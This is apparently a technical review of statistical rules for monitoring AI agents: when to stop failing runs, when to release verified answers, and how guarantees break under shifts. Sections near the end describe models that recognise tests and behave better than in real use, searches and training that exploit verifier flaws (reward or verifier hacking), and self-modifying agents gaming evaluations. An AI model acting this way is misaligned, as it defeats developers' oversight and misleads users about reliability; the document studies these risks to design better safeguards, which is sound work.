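Split conformal prediction has a weaker guarantee and would need only nine successful runs for a 10% target. The stronger guarantee also makes the monitor less likely to stop a run. With 100 successful runs, e-valuator sets its alarm threshold at the third-highest maximum, so the alarm would have stopped only two of them.

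### Tests on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents. Aviary and OctoTools both call tools. Aviary answered grade-school mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and OctoTools answered medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step through two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH and AIME, and a broad multiple-choice test, MMLU-Pro. The researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and repeated each experiment with 50 random splits.

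E-valuator's measured false-alarm rate stayed within the target on all six datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with a target of 40%.

| Alarm | Failing runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio passes a randomized version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier's score passes a threshold set from successful runs | 36% | 12% |
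| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

The second method would guarantee the 40% target if the ratio were exact. It exceeded the target only slightly here, and Sadhuka and colleagues attribute such violations to errors in the estimated ratio. The third method sets its threshold as e-valuator does but uses the verifier's score instead of the ratio. It caught far fewer failures, partly because its false-alarm rate was far below the permitted level. This may be because Haiku often gave the same few round scores, and a threshold can't separate runs with equal scores.

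Few users would accept a monitor that may stop 40% of successful runs. A stricter target leaves more failing runs undetected.

On MATH, e-valuator reduced accuracy from 57% to 49% and used 84% of the original tokens. Alarms based directly on the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens to keep a similar accuracy. But e-valuator lost 14% of the correct answers to save 16% of the tokens, so tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%, not counting the computation needed to run the verifier. In their best case, Sadhuka and colleagues kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which is 11% fewer tokens per correct answer.

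### When early stopping pays

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a simple condition for when stopping saves money. Let g be the share of the agent's costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the false-alarm rate. Monitoring changes the total cost by a factor of 1 − g + m and the number of successes by a factor of 1 − r. The cost per success therefore falls only if

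g > m + r.

Liang and colleagues trained StopLoss, a monitor made up of small language models, to predict from a coding agent's last three actions whether the run will fail. They compared it with large models that read the same text, and Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, using Opus 5 as the monitor avoided 16% of the agent's costs, but the monitoring cost 45% of the original total, so the cost per success rose by about a third.

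StopLoss cost far less to run but caught few failures on this benchmark. It stopped 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs and 5% of its failing ones, and the cost per success fell by 4.5%. It never raised an alarm on Sonnet's runs.

### Failures that show only late

The share of failures that an alarm catches at a given false-alarm rate depends on how well the risk scores separate failing runs from successful ones. Researchers often measure this separation by AUROC, the probability that a random failing run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

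In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on long web searches and expert-level questions. They asked the agent for its confidence at every step, calculated several measures of uncertainty from its token probabilities, and measured the AUROC of these signals. At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal was above 0.60.

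If the scores of successful and failing runs are normally distributed with equal variance, a single check with an AUROC of 0.60 catches about 10% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 43%.

This seems to be partly because agents often change their approach. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch to a new approach. Low confidence in an approach is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent is about to abandon that approach. Li and colleagues found it more effective to let the run finish and use the final confidence to decide whether to try again.

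The model's internal activations may give an earlier warning. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict failure from the activations of three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. The AUROC was 0.86 after the first round for one combination of model and task, but close to chance for the first two rounds for another. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, a monitor using these classifiers saved 25% to 60% of tokens. These tasks last at most 20 rounds, so the results don't contradict those on long searches. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give their customers.

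### When most alarms are false

An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off in 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The fraction of stopped runs that were really failing also depends on how often the agent fails, so when failures are rare, most alarms can be false.

As an agent improves, a smaller share of an alarm's stops are correct if its error rates stay the same. On HotpotQA, e-valuator stops 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Suppose the same rates apply to an agent that succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks. The alarm would stop 78 failing runs and 279 successful ones, so only 22% of the stopped runs would be failing. If the agent succeeded on only 500 tasks, the alarm would stop 390 failing runs and 155 successful ones, and 72% of the stopped runs would be failing.

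In the first case, 97% of the runs that finish succeed (621 of 643), compared with 90% without the alarm. But total successes fall from 900 to 621 unless the developer restarts the stopped runs.

Liang and colleagues report real cases of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, where 306 of Luna's 425 runs succeeded, the monitor GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 24 failing runs and 25 successful ones. On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss stopped 30 failing runs and 40 successful ones. The cost per success still fell by 24%, because total costs fell by about 45% and successes by 28%. This trade suits someone with a large supply of tasks and a fixed budget, but not a user who needs a particular bug fixed.

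### Limiting missed failures instead

A developer who worries more about missed failures can swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail, and the ratio measures evidence of success. The threshold comes from the highest ratios that past failing runs reached, and the monitor clears a new run when its ratio passes this threshold. With a 10% target, a failing run has at most a 10% chance of ever being cleared, averaged over calibration sets. This resembles Cho and Sun's bound on false releases, although their null hypothesis is about the task rather than a single run.

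Setting the threshold now requires 49 failing runs in the calibration set. An agent that fails 10% of the time would need about 980 runs in total to provide them, if the runs are again split in half. The guarantee also no longer limits how many successful runs the monitor holds back.

Swapping the hypotheses also makes it harder to save computation. A run that the monitor hasn't cleared by step five may still pass the threshold at step six, so not being cleared is no reason to stop it. The developer could use both thresholds, one to stop runs and the other to clear them. Some runs would pass neither, and the two bounds don't limit how many.

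### Runs longer than the calibration runs

An alarm based on the exact ratio would keep its guarantee for runs of any length. If the threshold comes from past runs, the guarantee covers unusually long runs only if they are as common in deployment as in the population the calibration set came from. This guarantee may fail if the developer raises the step limit or gives the agent longer tasks, because successful runs then go through more checks.

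Sadhuka and colleagues claimed in their ICLR submission's abstract that E-valuator allows monitoring "over arbitrarily long sequences of actions", but they rightly omitted this phrase from their ICML 2026 abstract. E-valuator has no classifier for steps beyond the last one at which its training data contain both outcomes, so it reuses the last classifier it has. That classifier takes a fixed number of scores. If it keeps using the earliest scores, the ratio stops changing and the monitor can't detect later mistakes. If it uses the latest scores, the monitor performs checks for which the developer may have little or no calibration data.

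StopLoss shows that a threshold set on some tasks can work badly on others. Liang and colleagues set one for GPT-5.6 Luna from the highest scores of 90 successful runs, on coding tasks other than the ones they tested it on. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%, with no margin for an unlucky sample. E-valuator would not have set a threshold from so few runs. The actual false-alarm rate was 1% on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

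Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs and a shift in the scores of successful runs contributed to this. The difference in length seems too small to be the main cause. The median successful run took 13 steps on Verified, which means three checks, and 16 on Pro, which means four. The calibration runs already had almost four checks on average.

Ruan and colleagues avoid additional checks by monitoring only the first six rounds, however long the run lasts. This leaves up to 14 rounds of the crafting game unmonitored, and they acknowledge that later checks would need new calibration. E-valuator also needs new calibration when a developer raises the step limit. With a 10% target, the developer needs at least 49 successful runs under the new limit to set a new threshold, plus other runs to retrain the classifiers.

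## Deciding when a checked answer can be released

A coding agent often works in a loop. It writes a program, a verifier scores it, and the agent revises the program until some rule releases the current version to the user. Abandoning hopeless runs saves money, but it doesn't show that the programs from the other runs are correct.

### Repeated chances for a wrong answer to pass

If the verifier never errs, the agent can stop at the first answer that passes, and the only remaining question is how many resources it uses to get there. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* studies this problem. When the verifier can make mistakes, a later pass is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

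Suppose an agent faces 100 programming tasks. On 70 of them, each attempt is right 90% of the time, and on the other 30 the agent is never right. The verifier passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones, and the agent releases the first program that passes. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, about 3% are wrong. The share rises to 20% on the second attempt, 70% on the third, and more than 99% on the fifth.

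*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern on a set of Python problems. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where false passes are more likely. If a wrong program is worse than no program, further attempts soon do more harm than good.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a single task. Let p be the chance that a program is correct, and let τ and f be the chances that the verifier passes a correct program and a wrong one. If the attempts are independent, any one program passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After up to N attempts, the system has released a correct program with probability

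(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first factor, the share of passing programs that are correct. With p = 20%, τ = 90% and f = 10%, the first factor is 69%, so the success rate can't exceed 69% however many attempts the agent makes. If p = 0, the first factor is zero but a program will still pass eventually, so an agent with no limit on its attempts always eventually releases a wrong program.

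Checking each answer several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language model judges on MATH-500, where at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, but barely changed the success rate. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same step cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many answers the system could choose from.

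A check can also miss the same kind of error every time. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a check for invented legal citations that built its search pattern from a list of known references. If an agent invented a case in a series of law reports that wasn't on the list, the check skipped it.

Raising the pass mark can also reduce the number of tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that made one attempt per task solved 32.5% of the tasks. When the system submitted only patches that a verifier scored at 0.5 or higher, this fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The plan produced by Iyengar's method therefore uses no verifier when one attempt is allowed, a lenient pass mark for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

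### Ranking a score among past failures

How far to trust a program that passes 29 of 30 visible tests depends on how often wrong programs score as high. To measure this, Cho and Sun ran their agent on a separate set of tasks and used the hidden tests to identify 309 wrong programs, each with a score on the visible tests. They kept the top-scoring 55%, a pool of 170 "hard negatives", of which 24 had passed all 30 visible tests.

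The system then converts each new score into a p-value by ranking it against the pool:

p = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high) / 171.

A perfect score has a p-value of 25/171, or 0.146. Passing 29 tests gives 37/171, or 0.216.

The pool leaves out low-scoring failures because they would make a mediocre score look impressive. On infeasible tasks, a valid p-value should be 0.20 or lower at most 20% of the time. Cho and Sun checked this with 88 wrong programs from ten other infeasible tasks. The share of p-values at or below 0.20 was 42% with all 309 failures in the pool, 22% with the top-scoring 65%, and 11% with the top-scoring 55%. They chose the least strict pool that passed the check, because a stricter one would also make it harder to release correct programs.

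### Accumulating evidence over several programs

Even a perfect score is weak evidence here, so the system accumulates evidence over successive programs, in the same way as the gambler's wealth in earlier examples. With Cho and Sun's main settings, each p-value multiplies the wealth by about

0.406 / p⁰·⁷,

with a cap for very small p-values. If p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier would be exactly 1, so this is a fair bet. If low p-values are rarer than that on infeasible tasks, the average is below 1. Wealth grows when p is below about 0.28 and shrinks otherwise.

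| Visible tests passed | Pool scores at least as high | p-value | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 24 | 0.146 | 1.559 |
| 29 of 30 | 36 | 0.216 | 1.185 |
| 26 of 30 | 50 | 0.298 | 0.947 |

The system releases the current program as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 10 for α = 10%. If this doesn't happen within ten programs, it abstains.

Task Mbpp/598 shows a successful release. It asks for a function that recognises Armstrong numbers, which equal the sum of their digits, each raised to the power of the number of digits. For example, 153 = 1³ + 5³ + 3³. The agent's first program was wrong but passed 26 of the 30 visible tests, which reduced the wealth to 0.947. Every later program was correct and passed all 30. The wealth rose to 1.476 after the second program, 2.302 after the third and 13.617 after the seventh, which the system released. The system had held back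 five correct programs before that. A rule based on the model's confidence would have released the wrong first program.

The small multipliers limit how strict the system can be. Ten perfect scores in a row raise the wealth only to about 85, so with these settings the system can never release a program if α is below about 1.2%. The problem is worse with fewer visible tests, because more wrong programs then get high scores. At α = 10%, Cho and Sun's system released programs on 77% of feasible tasks with 30 visible tests, 65% with 20, and none with 10.

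### From false releases to wrong answers

If the assumption about scores holds, the system releases a program on an infeasible task with probability at most α. The share of released programs that are wrong can be much higher than α if most tasks are infeasible, as in the earlier example with 1,000 tasks.

Cho and Sun derive a bound on this share. Let π be the share of tasks that are infeasible, β the share of feasible tasks on which the system releases something, and q the share of those releases that are wrong. The share of wrong programs among all releases is then at most

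q + (1 − q) × πα / (πα + (1 − π)β).

The fraction at the end is the largest possible share of releases that come from infeasible tasks. These releases all count as wrong, and q accounts for errors on feasible tasks.

In Cho and Sun's test with α = 5%, β was 74.3% and q was 0.9%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 tasks.

| Infeasible tasks | Releases on infeasible tasks, at most | Releases on feasible tasks | Wrong programs among those | Share of all releases that are wrong, at most |
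|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 520 | about 5 | 4% |
| 900 | 45 | 74 | about 1 | 38% |

The false-release bound is 5% in both rows. A developer who wanted at most 5% of releases to be wrong in the second case would need an α of about 0.36%, even if the system kept releasing as often on feasible tasks. That is below the 1.2% at which releases become impossible within ten programs. The calculation also treats β and q as known, although they were measured in one test.

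The system can release a wrong program on a feasible task because evidence accumulates for the task, not for a particular program. Mbpp/643 asks whether a word contains the letter z anywhere except at its start or end. The agent alternated between correct programs, which passed all 30 visible tests, and wrong ones, which passed 29. Both kinds increased the wealth, which was 7.483 after the seventh program, 8.869 after the eighth and 13.831 after the ninth. At α = 10%, the system released the ninth program, which was correct. At α = 12.5%, the threshold would have been 8, and the system would have released the eighth program, which was wrong.

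A developer could reduce such errors by releasing the program with the highest visible score so far instead of the current one. On Mbpp/643, that program would always have been correct. The change doesn't affect the bound, because the bound limits how often the system releases any program at all on an infeasible task.

### Bounding the share of wrong releases directly

*CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee closer to what most users want. The system solves competitive programming problems by revising its program after feedback from tests. For each revision step, a developer counts how many programs the system released at that step on past problems, and how many of those failed the hidden tests. An exact binomial calculation turns these counts into an upper limit on the share of wrong releases at that step. If the limit is at most 10% at every step, at most 10% of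 all released programs are wrong, except in the unlikely case that the past problems were misleading.

This takes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues allow a total chance of 2.5% that any of these limits is too low, and divide it among five revision steps and five versions of the agent, which leaves 0.1% for each limit. Even if none of the past releases were wrong, the developer would need 66 of them at a given step to establish a limit of 10%. That many may be hard to collect for the last steps, which only the more difficult problems reach.

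The two guarantees also differ when the mix of tasks changes. Wang and colleagues assume that past and future problems are independent draws from the same distribution, so their limit would no longer apply if the share of infeasible tasks rose from 30% to 90%. Cho and Sun's bound would still hold if the infeasible tasks were of the same kind as before, but it would allow a much larger share of wrong releases, as the table shows.

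### Results on 178 tasks

Cho and Sun tested their method on 30 infeasible and 148 feasible tasks that they had not used to build or choose the pool. They compared it with three simpler rules:

- the entropy rule releases a program when the model's average uncertainty about its tokens is below the level typical of correct programs;
- the stability rule releases a program when its visible score is at least 0.8 and differs from the previous program's score by at most one test;
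- the single-score rule releases the first program with a p-value of at most 0.20.

Only a perfect score has a p-value that low, so the single-score rule amounts to releasing the first program that passes all the visible tests. Many developers would do this without the rule.

| Rule | Infeasible tasks with a release | Feasible tasks with a release | Wrong among releases on feasible tasks | Average step of release on feasible tasks |
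|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% | 2.0 |
| Stability | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| First perfect visible score | 6.7% | 99.3% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 20% | 3.3% | 80.4% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 10% | 0% | 77.0% | 0% | 6.3 |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 5% | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 7.2 |

The entropy rule is clearly the worst, but the choice between accumulated evidence and the first perfect score is closer. Over all 178 tasks, releasing the first perfect score gave 143 correct programs and 6 wrong ones, while accumulated evidence at α = 10% gave 114 correct programs and no wrong ones. On these figures, giving up 29 correct programs to avoid 6 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong program does more than about five times as much harm as a correct one does good. Accumulated evidence also takes more computation, because the agent writes all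 ten programs before the system abstains. It would compare more favourably if most tasks were infeasible.

At α = 10%, there were no false releases in 30 tasks. This is weak evidence, because the result is also compatible with a true rate near 10%, about the most the bound allows.

A larger test can also mislead if it contains only the kinds of errors already used to improve the checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work to find and repair weaknesses in their automatic checks. The checks then accepted none of 209 versions damaged in the same ways, which suggests a false acceptance rate of at most 1.8%. When they introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the rate was 23.3%. Cho and Sun avoided this mistake by keeping their final tasks separate, although all their tasks came from the same benchmark.

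The results also apply only to the model tested. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, and found that wrong programs passed the standard tests more often when the model was more capable, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to detect. A pool of failures from a weaker model would understate how often a stronger model's wrong programs pass, so a developer who changes the model should build a new pool.

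### The same wrong score ten times

On Mbpp/74, the list-pattern task from the start of this report, each of the ten wrong programs passed 29 visible tests, so the wealth grew by the same factor each time. The wealth was 1.185 after the first program, 1.405 after the second and 5.469 after the tenth. The system abstained because the wealth stayed below 10, the threshold for α = 10%.

Only the limit of ten programs prevented the release. If the agent had continued in the same way, the wealth would have been 9.1 after the thirteenth program and 10.8 after the fourteenth, and the system would have released a wrong program. At α = 20% the threshold is 5, which the wealth passed at the tenth program. This accounts for the single false release in the table at that level.

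A false release on one task doesn't contradict a bound of 10% or 20%, but the pattern of scores is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind the bound. In the pool, 36 of 170 scores are 29 or higher, so the assumption implies that on an infeasible task, the chance of such a score is at most 21% at every step, whatever the earlier scores were. The chance of ten in a row would then be less than one in five million. Even with 30 infeasible tasks in the test, the chance of this happening on any of them would be less than one in 180,000.

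The assumption may be reasonable for an agent's first program. But after several identical scores, the agent is probably stuck on one mistake, and the next program will most likely get the same score. Ten runs of the same tests on essentially the same program provide little more evidence than one run, yet the system multiplies the wealth each time as though the score were new evidence. Writing every program from a fresh prompt wouldn't necessarily help, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

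Cho and Sun's check of the pool couldn't reveal this problem, because it measured how often low p-values occurred overall, not whether they occurred on the same task. Ten of the 88 wrong programs in that check had perfect visible scores, and the result would have been the same whether they came from ten tasks or one. They would have done little harm if each had come from a different task, but if all ten had come from one task, the system would have released a wrong program on it at the sixth step at α = 10%.

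The system also relies on repetition to release correct programs. On feasible tasks, 85% of first programs were already correct, and the wealth grew mainly because later programs were correct too and scored equally well. The method therefore works to the extent that correct programs, unlike wrong ones, keep scoring high. Cho and Sun prove that no release rule can separate feasible from infeasible tasks if their scores look alike, and that small violations of the assumption add up from step to step.

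A developer can avoid the assumption about individual steps by calibrating whole runs, as e-valuator does. The release threshold would be based on the highest wealth that the system reached on each of many past infeasible tasks. A run like the one on Mbpp/74 would then count as one observation with a maximum of 5.469, however many times its score was repeated. As with other whole-run calibration, the guarantee would apply only to tasks exchangeable with the past ones, and to runs with the same limit of ten programs.

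## The assumptions behind a stopping rule and how they fail

Calibrating whole runs removes the need for assumptions about individual steps, but the developer must still assume that future tasks and runs will resemble past ones. Every bound on an agent's errors depends on some assumption of this kind. A stopping rule also needs evidence that differs depending on whether the agent is succeeding or failing. Without it, the bound may hold even though the rule is useless.

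### Evidence that separates feasible from infeasible tasks

If a verifier's scores follow the same distribution on feasible and infeasible tasks, any rule that releases an answer on 5% of infeasible tasks also releases one on 5% of feasible tasks.

Cho and Sun extend this to evidence that differs somewhat between the two kinds of task. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A release is an event that depends only on what the system has observed, so

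P(release | feasible) ≤ P(release | infeasible) + distance.

With α = 5% and a distance of 0.3, the system can release answers on at most 35% of feasible tasks. Better bets or thresholds can't raise this limit, because it applies to every rule that uses the same observations. A system that limits false releases to 10% and releases answers on 77% of feasible tasks needs a distance of at least 0.67.

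Many rules can't reach the limit. Suppose a verifier gives a single verdict and passes 90% of feasible tasks and 60% of infeasible ones, so the distance is again 0.3. To release on only 5% of infeasible tasks, the system would have to release on a random one in twelve passes, and it would then release on just 7.5% of feasible tasks.

When this assumption fails, the system abstains on nearly everything, but the bound on false releases still holds. A developer can check for the problem by training a classifier to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, using equal numbers of past runs from each. The best possible accuracy is (1 + distance)/2, so an accuracy of 80% on new runs implies a distance of at least 0.6. A low accuracy is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might exist. Longer runs help only if the later steps provide new information; otherwise, the developer needs better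 tests.

### Small calibration errors over many steps

Cho and Sun's bets are fair only if scores on infeasible tasks are no higher than the reference pool implies. They also calculate what happens if this assumption is slightly wrong at every step.

Suppose the actual distribution of p-values at each step is within a total variation distance ε of the assumed one, and one score can multiply the wealth by at most M. The error moves a probability of at most ε to outcomes that each pay at most M, so the expected multiplier is at most 1 + Mε instead of 1. After T steps, the probability of a false release is at most

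α(1 + Mε)ᵀ.

With α = 5%, M = 2 and ε = 0.02, the upper bound on the error rate is about 7% after 10 steps and 36% after 50. From step 77 it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the error rate. The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, since the scores may have shifted in a harmless direction.

Cho and Sun describe the case M = 1, where the bound grows more slowly, as (1 + ε)ᵀ. But any useful system has an M above 1, because if no score can multiply the wealth by more than 1, the wealth never grows and the system never releases anything.

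An ε of 0.02 is hard to detect. Suppose 20% of p-values should fall below some threshold, but 22% do. A developer would need about 3,400 independent scores from infeasible tasks to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Cho and Sun checked their pool with 88 programs, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points even if the programs are independent. Capping the number of steps is therefore a better safeguard than testing for small errors. The bound also helps little when an agent repeats the same mistake, as on Mbpp/74, because the mismatch is then large at every step.

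### Model updates and new kinds of task

Larger changes can come from outside the agent. A company that hosts a model may replace it with a new version, and *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) lists this as one of the limits on reproducing its results. If the distribution of whole runs after an update is within total variation distance d of the distribution of calibration runs, an error rate of at most α becomes at most α + d, but nobody knows d in advance.

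A developer can record the model version with every run and regularly repeat a fixed set of tasks to look for changes. If the model, the verifier or the range of tasks changes, the developer needs a new reference pool but can keep Cho and Sun's release rule.

The mix of tasks can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a coding agent releases wrong answers on 2% of bug fixes and 32% of database migrations. If 90% of its tasks are bug fixes and the rest are migrations, its overall error rate is 5%. If a new customer raises the share of migrations to half, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though the error rate on each kind of task hasn't changed.

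The developer can detect this change by counting the tasks of each kind, without grading any answers. To detect a higher error rate within one kind of task, somebody has to check answers, and they can use an e-process to test the results. For example, an auditor who checks randomly chosen released answers can bet against the hypothesis that at most 5% are wrong, multiplying the wealth by 3 for each wrong answer and by about 0.895 for each right one. If 17% are wrong, the wealth will reach 20 after fewer than 40 audited answers on average.

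### Models that recognise a test

Calibration tasks often come from benchmarks, which may have unusually tidy instructions, dummy accounts and files that nobody uses. A model that detects these signs may work more carefully than it does for real users, or avoid behaviour it would otherwise show. If it does either, its calibration runs and real runs are not exchangeable.

Suppose a model releases wrong answers on 2% of tasks when it recognises a test and on 10% of real tasks. Running 3,000 tests instead of 300 gives a more precise estimate of the 2% but no information about the 10%. Test results alone therefore can't put an upper bound on how much worse the agent does in real use.

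Calibrating on tasks from real use reduces the problem if the copied environment looks real too. The developer can also compare test runs with real ones on features that don't require a known answer, such as the number of tool calls or the verifier's scores. If a classifier can easily tell the two apart, the model might too. A classifier's failure to do so is only weak reassurance, because the model may use details that the classifier doesn't.

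The most direct check is to grade a random sample of real runs. The developer should choose the sample after the runs have finished, so that the model cannot detect during a run whether it will be graded.

### How search finds a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can have a much higher error rate on the outputs that a search selects than on randomly chosen outputs. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are wrong but get a perfect score. A search through 195 outputs finds at least one of these 62% of the time, and will choose it over any correct output with a lower score.

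The figure of 195 comes from *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), which studies systems that generate many images and keep the best one. The paper describes "verifier hacking", in which the search overfits to the verifier's biases. For example, the search may choose an image that leaves out details from the prompt if the verifier rewards attractive images, or an ugly image if it rewards matching the prompt.

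Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined the problem for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) and showed that a weak model with unlimited attempts may still be less accurate than a strong model with one. In the earlier example of a model that is right 20% of the time, false passes kept the success rate at 69% or below, so it can't match a model that is right 90% of the time.

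This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the tests pass a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs. If the verifier passes 90% of the strong model's correct programs and 30% of its wrong ones, 96% of the programs that pass are still correct, because the model writes so few wrong ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For weak models, it could be zero when a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good. These experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, so the numbers are out of date, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows more generally that the loss from an imperfect verifier depends on both its errors and how well the generator covers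 the good answers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews more recent experiments in which a model learns from a verifier's verdicts during training. When the verifier had a flaw triggered by the word "python", the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a flaw triggered by the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, and 88% of the outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted were empty.

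A search at the time of use doesn't change the model's weights, so one shouldn't expect collapses this large. But an agent that sees its score and revises its work can also move towards answers that exploit a flaw. The training results suggest that the risk depends on whether the model can find the flaw and how reliably exploiting it raises the score, and an average error rate doesn't measure either of these.

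A developer can check for this by grading accepted answers separately for each attempt number. If the share of wrong answers rises with the number of attempts, the search is selecting the verifier's mistakes or reaching harder tasks. A lower limit on attempts may help in either case.

It also helps to keep a second verifier that never influences the search. Sengupta does this in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) with a coding agent called SEA. It writes its own tests from a bug's description and keeps only those that fail on the original code. These tests guide the search, and separate hidden tests grade the final patch. Sengupta claims at one point that a bad self-written test can never mark a wrong patch as correct, but rightly acknowledges in the limitations section that it can.

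A second verifier is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for research in economic theory, warns that a false lemma would go undetected if the model proposing the proof and the model checking it both accepted the lemma. It also warns about numerical checks that use only one random seed.

### The validation gap in a graph of steps

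Some systems plan a task as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which steps depend on others. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a design in which a node counts as finished only when its output passes a check. Each node has a time limit and a maximum number of retries, so every run eventually ends. However, a run can end with every node marked as finished and still contain errors.

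Wei calls this the validation gap. If a passing output at node v is correct with probability pᵥ, and errors are independent, all outputs are correct with probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

For 20 nodes with a probability of 99% each, this is about 82%. The independence assumption matters little here, because by the union bound the probability is at least 80% even if the errors are related, as long as each node's output is wrong in at most 1% of the runs that pass every check.

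It is more important to measure the right pᵥ. In the formula, pᵥ must be the share of passing outputs that are correct, although Wei describes it as the reliability of the check. As in Iyengar's formula, that share depends on how often the model is right as well as on the check, so a developer can't take pᵥ from a test of the same check on easier steps.

Wei suggests checking important nodes with code instead of a language model, and having a person review critical ones. He also expects later nodes to expose some errors by failing when their inputs are wrong. A missing file would cause such a failure, but a report based on the wrong exchange rate may pass every later check. The proposal has not been implemented or tested yet, so nobody has measured how many errors these checks would miss.

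### An error rate for all tasks and the risk on one

Even if every assumption holds, a 5% error rate is usually an average over tasks. In the earlier example, it averaged a 2% rate for bug fixes and a 32% rate for migrations. A user who needs a migration would like a guarantee for that particular migration.

Vladimir Vovk proved in 2012 that methods that return a set of candidate answers cannot give a useful guarantee of this kind from past examples alone, and Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani extended the result in 2021. The proof applies to methods that guarantee 95% coverage for each individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. If the same input practically never occurs twice, such a method must include each possible answer at least 95% of the time for almost every new input, so its sets contain nearly all possible answers.

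Past examples give no information about a new task unless we assume that similar tasks have similar outcomes. Suppose a release rule guarantees that, on each individual task, it will release a wrong answer with probability at most 5%. Now consider a task that isn't in the calibration set. If the agent were always wrong on this task and a tiny group of tasks like it, but its results on all other tasks were unchanged, the calibration set would almost certainly look the same, so the rule would behave the same way. To meet its guarantee, the rule can therefore release an answer on the new task at most 5% of the time, even if the agent is always right.

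Evidence from the task itself can avoid this limit, but only for claims it can test. Certified majorities hold for each question separately because all the votes are answers to that question, but the majority answer can still be wrong.

A partial remedy is to give a separate guarantee for each group of tasks. The developer could calibrate one threshold on past bug fixes and another on past migrations, so that the error rate is at most 5% for each. Every group then needs enough data. E-valuator needs at least 116 successful runs to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, so ten groups would need at least 1,160. The developer also has to define the groups before looking at which runs failed. The error rate within a group is an average, so it may still be much higher for migrations of very large databases than for other migrations.

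A guarantee could instead cover every possible group above a certain size, including groups that nobody has named. If a group makes up at least 10% of tasks and has an error rate above 5%, it contributes more than 0.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. An overall rate of at most 0.5%, a bound ten times as strict, therefore guarantees a rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of tasks. Barber and colleagues show that without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this simple approach.

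### Agents that change themselves

An agent that rewrites its own prompts or tools can invalidate its calibration, because the runs used for calibration came from a different version. It may also choose changes that exploit weaknesses in the evaluation.

Sengupta's SEA keeps the underlying language model frozen. The agent can only change how often it uses each of several short strategy instructions and edit its harness, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and step limits. To test a harness edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a confidence sequence for the difference in their scores. It accepts the edit only if the lower end of the interval, after a correction, is no worse than a small permitted loss.

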